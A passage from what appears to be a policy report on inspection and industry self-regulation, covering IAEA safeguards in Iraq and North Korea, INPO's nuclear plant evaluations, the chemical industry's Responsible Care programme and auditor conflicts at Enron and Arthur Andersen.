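Better instruments narrow the gap. In a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, the IAEA could not account for slightly less than 0.3% of the material. At that rate, the example plant would have an uncertainty of 24 kg, still three significant quantities. Monthly stocktaking also helps detect a sudden theft, because 1% of a month's throughput is under 7 kg. But an instrument that reads 1% too high every month still produces the same 80 kg error by the end of the year, which could conceal a gradual theft. This is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras, and keeps inspectors permanently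 at some plants.

Most safeguarded sites were much simpler than those that processed nuclear material in bulk. Mullen's *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review for the Los Alamos National Laboratory from around 1990, counted about 500 nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, of which about 60 were bulk-processing sites. Iraq's reactors were among the simpler sites, and the accounts for their fuel were sound.

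### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and their fuel, about twice a year. After the war, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear programme, and Iraq agreed to let IAEA teams go anywhere without notice.

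Iraqi officials still obstructed the inspectors. In June 1991 they refused inspectors entry to a site, but the inspectors saw workers loading lorries with parts of electromagnetic separators, machines that enrich uranium. In September a team seized documents, refused to hand some of them back, and spent four days confined to a car park. By the end of October, the IAEA had found three secret enrichment programmes, each using a different method, and conclusive evidence of work on a bomb. Fischer cites an unofficial French estimate of 20,000 workers at more than 30 sites. Iraq was probably still years from a weapon. According to a press report, bomb designers from four nuclear powers who studied the documents in 1992 estimated that it had been three or more years away.

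Before the war, routine inspections had covered only four of the 85 structures at Tuwaitha. Some of the others housed central parts of the weapons programme, but Iraq had not declared nuclear material in them, so routine inspectors could not go in. A high earth bank hid much of the site. Wider access at Tuwaitha would not have been enough, since most of the programme's sites were elsewhere and the IAEA did not know where to look. National intelligence agencies apparently missed the scale of the programme too.

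The inspectors accounted for all the fuel that Iraq had declared. Their earlier finding that Iraq had not diverted declared material was right, although they had missed a few grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated. The inspections could not show that Iraq had no weapons programme, though an outsider might easily have taken the finding as evidence of that. More visits to the same four structures would not have helped, because the chance of discovering the secret enrichment plants from there was close to zero.

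The checks on declared material also had a weakness. In 1995 Iraqi officials disclosed a wartime plan to seize the reactor fuel just after an inspection and make a single bomb. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA set the frequency of its visits by the amount in each reactor, and neither reactor held a significant quantity. Fischer calculates that counting the whole stock would have meant at least four visits a year. Inspectors could then have discovered a theft within three months instead of six.

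### Checking that a declaration is complete

A state's declaration is correct if the material it lists is where the state says it is, in the stated amount and form, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by remeasuring a sample of the listed items. To test completeness, they need evidence from outside the declaration, such as satellite images, trade records or traces of undeclared work.

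The IAEA soon had a chance to try this in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing. Chemical analysis showed that there had been several rounds, and American satellite images revealed two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. Unlike the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, he could do this without a request from another government. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Under the deal it reached with the United States in 1994, the inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two structures. They had shown that the declaration was false, but they still did not know how much plutonium it left out.

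The IAEA wanted a less confrontational way to get access to undeclared sites. In May 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. The protocol made three main changes.

- **Wider declarations.** States must describe all their nuclear fuel-cycle activities, including the purpose of every building at a nuclear site and the manufacture of parts for enrichment plants, even where no nuclear material is present.
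- **Complementary access.** Inspectors can go beyond the strategic points to any building on a nuclear site, and to certain related factories elsewhere. The state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets.
- **Environmental sampling.** Inspectors can collect dust, water, soil or vegetation and look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria can identify femtogram amounts of uranium and similar elements; a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram.

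Under these rules, the inspectors could have asked to enter the other 81 structures at Tuwaitha without accusing Iraq of anything. A secret plant in the desert would still have been hard to find, but Iraq would have had to omit more suppliers and factories from its declaration, and each omission would have given the IAEA another chance to notice an inconsistency. The protocol still limits searching, because it forbids the agency to verify the new information "mechanistically or systematically".

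The IAEA's need for a new legal instrument to carry out these measures was disputed. The 1971 agreement already gave it a right and a duty to ensure that safeguards covered *all* of a state's peaceful nuclear material, which implies some power to look for undeclared material. But Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a legal commentary that draws on a Brookhaven study of the talks, describes the need for further authority as a fundamental issue for many of the proposed measures. The Board therefore split the measures. In 1995 it approved those that needed no new authority, and it put the rest into the protocol.

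### Limited access as the price of inspection

Defenders of the 1971 limits reply that without them there would have been fewer inspections, or none, in the countries that mattered most. The Soviet Union wanted the NPT chiefly to keep watch on West Germany, and some of Japan's neighbours had similar worries about Japan. Neither West Germany nor Japan would ratify until it knew what inspection would involve. Ungerer thought that a failure in the committee would have impeded ratification in several countries, if not prevented it. Fischer, who was at the IAEA at the time, calls the agency's technical justification for its special arrangements with Euratom and Japan "a convenient fiction". The real purpose was to get them to ratify, which the Euratom states did in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

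Demands for stronger inspection can leave an activity with no inspection. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

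The advocates of wider access probably still conceded more than they had to. They had a strong bargaining position, because West Germany, Belgium and Italy needed American nuclear fuel, and under the NPT the United States could not lawfully go on supplying it unless they accepted safeguards. Protecting secrets inside a fuel factory also did not require closing every undeclared building on the site to inspectors, as the managed access in the 1997 protocol shows. Some European governments still objected to the protocol on much the same grounds as in 1970, warning of risks to proprietary information and unequal burdens.

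The IAEA also has to claim the same powers in every country with this type of agreement. Rules that West Germany and Japan had sought to protect their industrial secrets therefore applied to Iraq, which used them to hide a bomb programme. Changing the rules took 26 years, and the resulting protocol binds only the states that agree to it.

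## The nuclear power industry's own inspectorate in the United States

American companies that run nuclear power plants pay for their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta. They founded it in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

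Every company that operates an American nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, fines them and can close them. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies sat on its board, and members' dues provided most of its $81.6 million budget. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help, and they often exceed legal requirements. Its advisory council, drawn mainly from outside the nuclear industry, does not make decisions.

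### How INPO evaluates a plant

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. It described evaluation teams of about 20 people, a third of them permanent INPO inspectors and another third employees of nuclear companies on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies for that one evaluation. These peers know from their own work how a plant goes wrong, and they take useful ideas home. They also know that the host's staff may one day evaluate them.

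The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluated each site about every two years. A team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more reviewing its findings and writing the report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering, training and management. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage plants to tick boxes.

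INPO has since changed the format. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial in which the full team spent one week at the plant and a smaller team returned two weeks later to confirm the findings. INPO now also monitors data from every plant between visits. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's executive vice president, said that just under 70% of plants were in the category that needs least attention.

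After an evaluation, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, and the company's chief executive hears it in private. At a conference each November, INPO's president reveals every site's grade to the assembled chief executives, without their staff in the room. Around 2011, roughly 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

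### Why companies listen to INPO

Nuclear companies put up with this because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* that the companies "sink or swim together". (The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relies on similar pressure from peers.)

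The law also makes each company help pay for the others' major accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance, every operator must buy as much private cover as the market offers. If a major accident costs more than that, all the operators owe an extra "retrospective" premium. A careless company can therefore cost its competitors money, which gives them a reason to watch it.

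Insurers also put pressure on utilities. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It reads INPO's evaluation reports for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to improve, and the company would then struggle to get insurance, though INPO had never done this by 2007. However, GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the insurers covering harm to the public did not receive the reports.

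### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators found declining performance there in December 1984 and warned the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described these events in a confidential letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

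One standard that INPO's evaluators applied was that managers should "monitor and assess station activities" to improve performance. This is hardly more precise than the forensic software standard that laboratories could meet with little testing. The evaluators still found that Peach Bottom fell short, because they were experienced and had no need to please the plant's managers. A loose standard does less harm when the auditor is demanding, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor's judgement.

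The National Commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for almost 15 months after its executives learned it had received one. Pate met them privately, wrote again and sent another team. The NRC was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive. By then INPO had seen some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

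On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Pate's letter, the sleeping was discovered by six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to help make its operators more professional. They complained to managers without result, then went to the NRC. INPO had not uncovered the sleeping through its visits or grades.

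In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the file of an internal investigation. Pate telephoned to insist that a safety organisation had a right to know, and after a long argument the company let one INPO manager read the file at its headquarters. The interviews in it described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands, and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. The problems the company had reported to INPO were milder.

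In a letter to the board dated 11 January 1988, Pate blamed senior managers for tolerating low standards. He wrote that the company had removed operators and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters to account. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners. Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later. The chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local group critical of nuclear power. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, and a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

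INPO had criticised the company privately for three years, but the same executives had stayed in charge. Its criticism had more effect after the NRC closed the plant, because the company was then losing money every month and needed permission to restart. How much the letter added is hard to judge, since the NRC had already rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant alone. But the two top executives left only after INPO's criticism reached the board and the public.

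### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

INPO saw Peach Bottom's decline early but could not stop it. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was a harder test of inspectors' ability to detect problems. On 5 March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, one of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Leaking boric acid had corroded the metal. No accident followed, but GAO called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

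There had been warning signs. Boric acid and corrosion particles had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and deposits had built up on air coolers and the lid itself. An NRC task force concluded in *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. Sharing such experience between plants is one of INPO's main jobs.

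INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether it had marked Davis-Besse down before 2002. The regulator's ratings were public but showed no problem at the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* notes that the NRC gave it only green marks for the first quarter of 2002, which made it look like one of the best in the Midwest.

An earlier failure at the same plant suggests that evaluators can miss such damage when they find a plant's procedures convincing but don't examine its components closely. An NRC team reviewed Davis-Besse's management controls in the summer of 1984 but did not foresee the equipment failures and operator errors that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then replaced these reviews with detailed inspections of particular safety systems. GAO reports that NRC staff had considered INPO's evaluations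 similar to the management reviews, though more comprehensive.

INPO's confidential report on the corrosion blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that somebody leaked it to The New York Times. Without the leak, INPO's members could still have acted on the warning, but people living near their plants would not have known of it. INPO told every plant to study the case, and in 2003 it began specialist visits to look for boric acid corrosion.

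### Secrecy in exchange for candour

INPO and its members agree to keep evaluation reports confidential. The NRC stations inspectors at each plant. Under the rules GAO examined in 1991, these inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plant but could not keep or copy them, or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO argued to GAO that publication would make staff less frank. It also argued that a company under public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements, when INPO wanted it to exceed them. The argument about frankness is strongest for an operator describing his own mistake to somebody from another plant, because what he says could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

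The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested some of INPO's analyses of events at plants under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO had given these reports to the NRC on condition that it would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused, and in August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that commercial or financial information is exempt if somebody gives it to the government voluntarily and would not normally publish it. Because the rule covers only voluntary disclosure, INPO has a reason to prefer a cooperative arrangement with the NRC to a legal duty to hand over its reports.

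Secrecy also reduced what the NRC published. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so the loss was small, and companies' event reports made many of the facts public anyway. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

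Peach Bottom weakens the case for secrecy. Its managers were defensive with INPO and held back the worst of what they knew, even though INPO's reviews were confidential. Secrecy also kept out officials with a legitimate interest. In September 1988, after months of asking, Pennsylvania's governor ordered the company and INPO to release files on the plant, and the state did not reach an agreement on access until the following February. INPO already removes the plant's name from the lessons it circulates to members, so it could probably publish more of them without identifying anyone. Publishing grades would be riskier, because evaluators might hesitate to give a 4 that could frighten investors.

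### Whether INPO made plants safer

INPO has admirers outside the industry, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI industry bodies from nuclear power. American plants improved after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

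These figures do not separate INPO's effect from other changes. Every operator joined, so no American plants outside the system are available for comparison. The NRC also changed its inspections, operators gained experience, and companies replaced troublesome parts such as steam generators. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This evidence is more direct, but it concerns reliability, and Davis-Besse shows how a company can pursue production at the expense of safety.

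The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that the inspectorate works, because meltdowns are rare. Suppose the inspectorate had no effect, and 100 reactors each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The expected number of accidents over 20 years would be one, but there would still be a 37% chance of none.

INPO probably did improve safety, because it spread knowledge of failures between plants and made chief executives answer for poor performance. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who saw it work, much of it from the industry, along with Rees's favourable history. Nobody has shown how large the effect was, or that it would have survived without the NRC.

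### Startups that have not joined

Companies that want to build new kinds of reactor are putting INPO's universal membership under strain. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. INPO had done better in the wider market, with 11 reactor vendors in the scheme and non-disclosure agreements signed with seven more companies.

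Some startups worry about their intellectual property. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen how INPO improves reliability and tend to regard it as more red tape. Many newcomers have only a design, so they have no running plant to lose if the public turns against nuclear power.

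An accident at a startup's reactor could harm the established companies as much as an accident at one of their own plants, but they cannot make a startup join INPO. Insurers may be able to, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to insure a reactor and how much to charge. The NRC's training rule will also bring many newcomers into contact with INPO, which runs the industry's system for accrediting training. But the reactors in the Energy Department's programme do not go through the usual NRC licensing, and Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what to do about them.

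The NRC is planning fewer inspections at power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's process as far more intrusive than the NRC's. The agency reasoned similarly in 1982, when it cut its management reviews from 10 a year to between three and six because INPO was doing comparable work. But all the operating companies were INPO members then. If the NRC now applied the same reasoning to startups outside INPO, those startups would face less scrutiny from the regulator and none from their peers.

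## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The company later had a leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American and British trade associations adopted it in 1989. The American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), became the American Chemistry Council in 2000.

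*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polling in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Unless they lived near a plant, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its reputation by acting alone. The CMA therefore required every member to adopt Responsible Care. *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many other countries, companies could belong to the national association without adopting it.

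### Codes without targets

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means managing a product's safety after it leaves the plant. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no level of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount or a date, so a company that made any effort would probably have complied. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

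Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline, and that only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place. It also began telling one of its committees which companies were behind, so that board members and staff could urge those companies to do more. King and Lenox quote a board member who called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

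Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association expelled none. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and a trade association depends on its members' dues. INPO also depended on dues, but it sent its own evaluators into plants and had the backing of a federal regulator.

From the mid-1990s, members could volunteer for a check by a team of managers from other chemical companies and a few outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team might confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but it did not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through the process by July 2000.

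Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organisation, telephoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

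Chemical distributors, who store and deliver the manufacturers' products, had a stricter programme. Their association ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies to an outside reviewer, and later ended nine more for refusing on-site audits. It could do this because distributors needed to satisfy the manufacturers. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check their distributors' practices, and a manufacturer could switch to another distributor. Nash cites interviews with 16 mid-sized companies in Responsible Care, all of which had set up audits of the firms that carried their chemicals. Some had changed a good deal inside their own plants, while others had mostly written down what they already did.

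### Why poor performers might join

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. A company with high emissions has more to gain from a label of responsibility than a clean company does, because it has more to fear from lawsuits, campaigners and regulators. If nobody checks its conduct, it can get the label for little more than the membership fee. A related danger is moral hazard, in which a company joins in good faith but then makes less effort because the label protects it.

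The label had some value with regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. They focused on planned inspections because, unlike inspections that follow an accident, these are not triggered by a plant's current performance. The difference was too small to lower members' overall chance of an inspection.

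Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that voluntary programmes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from both problems. He draws on his work with King and on research with Nash that compared the firms attracted by four trade associations' programmes. In the chemical industry, he writes, a few large, cleaner companies joined to protect the industry's name, and a larger number of dirtier ones joined for cover. Many small companies stayed out and benefited from any improvement in the industry's reputation without contributing to it.

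Responsible Care is an awkward test of this theory, however, because most of its early members were enrolled through a lobbying association they already belonged to, which dated from 1872, rather than joining for the label. Large polluters have good reason to pay for lobbying, so the association's members might have been heavy polluters even if Responsible Care had never existed.

Researchers cannot judge the programme by comparing members' emissions with non-members'. Suppose members' plants would each emit 100 units without the programme, non-members' plants each emit 50, and the programme cuts members' emissions by 10%. Members' plants would still emit 90 units each, so a simple comparison would make a useful programme look harmful. Comparing rates of improvement is better, but it can make the programme look more effective than it is, because dirtier plants often have cheap reductions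 still to make.

### Whether members cut emissions faster

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals every year. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.

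Members were larger and better known than other firms, worked in dirtier sectors of the industry, and polluted more than was typical even for those sectors. From 1990 to 1996, they also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a model that controls for lasting differences between firms. That model estimates the programme's effect mostly from the few firms that joined or left during those years, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are fairly confident that members did not improve faster, but less confident that they improved more slowly.

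The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. But King and Lenox found that only non-members reduced their emissions faster after the programme began than before. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address self-selection more directly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They look for "instruments", factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect emissions at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. Membership would also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, but the pressure gives Dow no other reason to change what it does there. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is the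 likely cause.

Their final estimate, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It implied that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9%. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The result depends on the instruments. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, the New Jersey pressure would affect Louisiana's emissions directly and the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in statistical tests, but such tests cannot rule it out. In an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The two teams' work is good evidence that the early programme did not cut emissions much, but weaker evidence that it increased them.

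In the draft's data, members' toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. A trade association could still truthfully publish those figures as a success, even though members had started from a much higher level and the figures do not show how far their emissions would have fallen without the programme.

When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council replied that a modern management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He also cited Responsible Care's recognition at that year's World Summit in Johannesburg. He made a fair point about the programme's future, but did not answer the findings about the 1990s.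 Lenox agreed that the industry was getting cleaner, and credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production.

### Fewer accidents at members' plants

Routine emissions are a poor guide to the risk of an accident like the disaster that prompted Responsible Care. A plant can release very little in a normal year and still have a faulty valve on a large tank of poison. The inventory also relies on companies' own reports. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more fully than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were.

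Studying accidents directly gives much more favourable results for the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, again using instrumental variables to account for self-selection. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. These accidents were serious. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they define a reportable accident as one that kills somebody or puts at least three people in hospital.

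The size of the effect is uncertain. When the same researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of their first estimate. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and the larger estimate depends on the choice of instrumental variables. Both methods indicate that members became safer, and even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

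Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys the owner's plant and kills its workers, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on other people. Companies would then want to learn from one another about preventing accidents, even if nobody checked that they did. The benefit may not have lasted, since Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995 through 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

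Accident records can show a difference across thousands of plants but, as with reactor meltdowns, a clean record at one plant is only weak evidence that it is safe. The larger estimate implies that plants outside the programme had about 4.3 serious accidents per 100 plants a year. At that rate, a plant would still have a 64% chance of going ten years without one. If the programme cut the risk by 69.3%, the chance would rise to about 88%.

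### Third-party certification from 2005

By 2002 the old codes had lost much of their purpose. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that American laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988. Customers were also asking for better proof. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford wanted an independent audit.

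The association approved mandatory certification in June 2002, and the scheme started in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditing firms visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants. They certify the company against either Responsible Care's own management system or a version that incorporates ISO 14001. As is normal with ISO certificates, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

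Researchers have tested whether certification helped by comparing how members' and non-members' results changed after 2005. If both groups improved equally, certification probably did little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

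Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, which are rare. But a large benefit is unlikely, plausibly because of what the audits cover. Certifiers check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress towards them. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so an honest and thorough auditor could certify a company whose plants are among the dirtiest of their kind.

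## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: US accounting and a trial in Gujarat

Companies in Responsible Care choose and pay the firms that certify them. Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and an accountant who refuses to approve a client's figures may lose the client. Until 2002 the accounting profession policed this conflict of interest. Congress then gave the job to a separate board, but companies went on paying their auditors. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers went further and took away plants' power to choose and pay their pollution auditors.

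### How accountants policed themselves

The profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the standards for conducting an audit. A separate private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, wrote the rules for companies' accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had legal authority over what companies disclosed but let these two bodies set most of the standards.

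In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the institute set up a section for firms that audited public companies. Every three years each member had to undergo a peer review, in which another accounting firm examined its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The firm under review normally chose and paid the reviewer. The largest firms reviewed one another, and none ever failed a review. Reviewers could leave out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, although those were the most likely to have gone wrong.

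Unlike INPO, the accountants' scheme had no permanent inspectors. A five-member Public Oversight Board monitored the peer reviews and could recommend changes, but it could not punish a firm. The firms it oversaw funded it through their dues.

The profession used that control over money in 2000. An investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditors' personal investments, mostly by staff who owned shares in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the board to examine whether the other large firms were obeying the same rules. In May the institute's section for public-company auditors told the board it would not pay for the work.

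### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. A few weeks earlier it had admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, largely by keeping certain partnerships out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen could have lost $52 million a year by quarrelling with Enron over the accounts.

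Some of Andersen's staff had seen the danger. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen removed him from decisions on Enron's accounts. Andersen's staff could find at least part of the problem, but the client could influence whether their objections counted.

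The consulting fees made the conflict of interest worse, but the $25 million audit fee would have created one anyway. Studies that looked for a general link between consulting fees and faulty accounts in those years had mixed results. Andersen's valuable reputation should have made it careful, but the partners who served Enron gained directly from keeping the client happy, while the harm from a ruined reputation would fall on the whole firm.

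Peer review did not reveal the problems with Andersen's audits. Deloitte & Touche, another of the five big firms, reviewed Andersen in 2001, the year Andersen paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. In early January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed. Deloitte had concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance that it was following professional standards. The review did not cover the Enron audit.

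The Public Oversight Board voted later that month to disband. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants.

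The audit firms cannot cut off the board's funding. The board's main income is a compulsory fee, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for 2026. Public companies pay $280.3 million of this, and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

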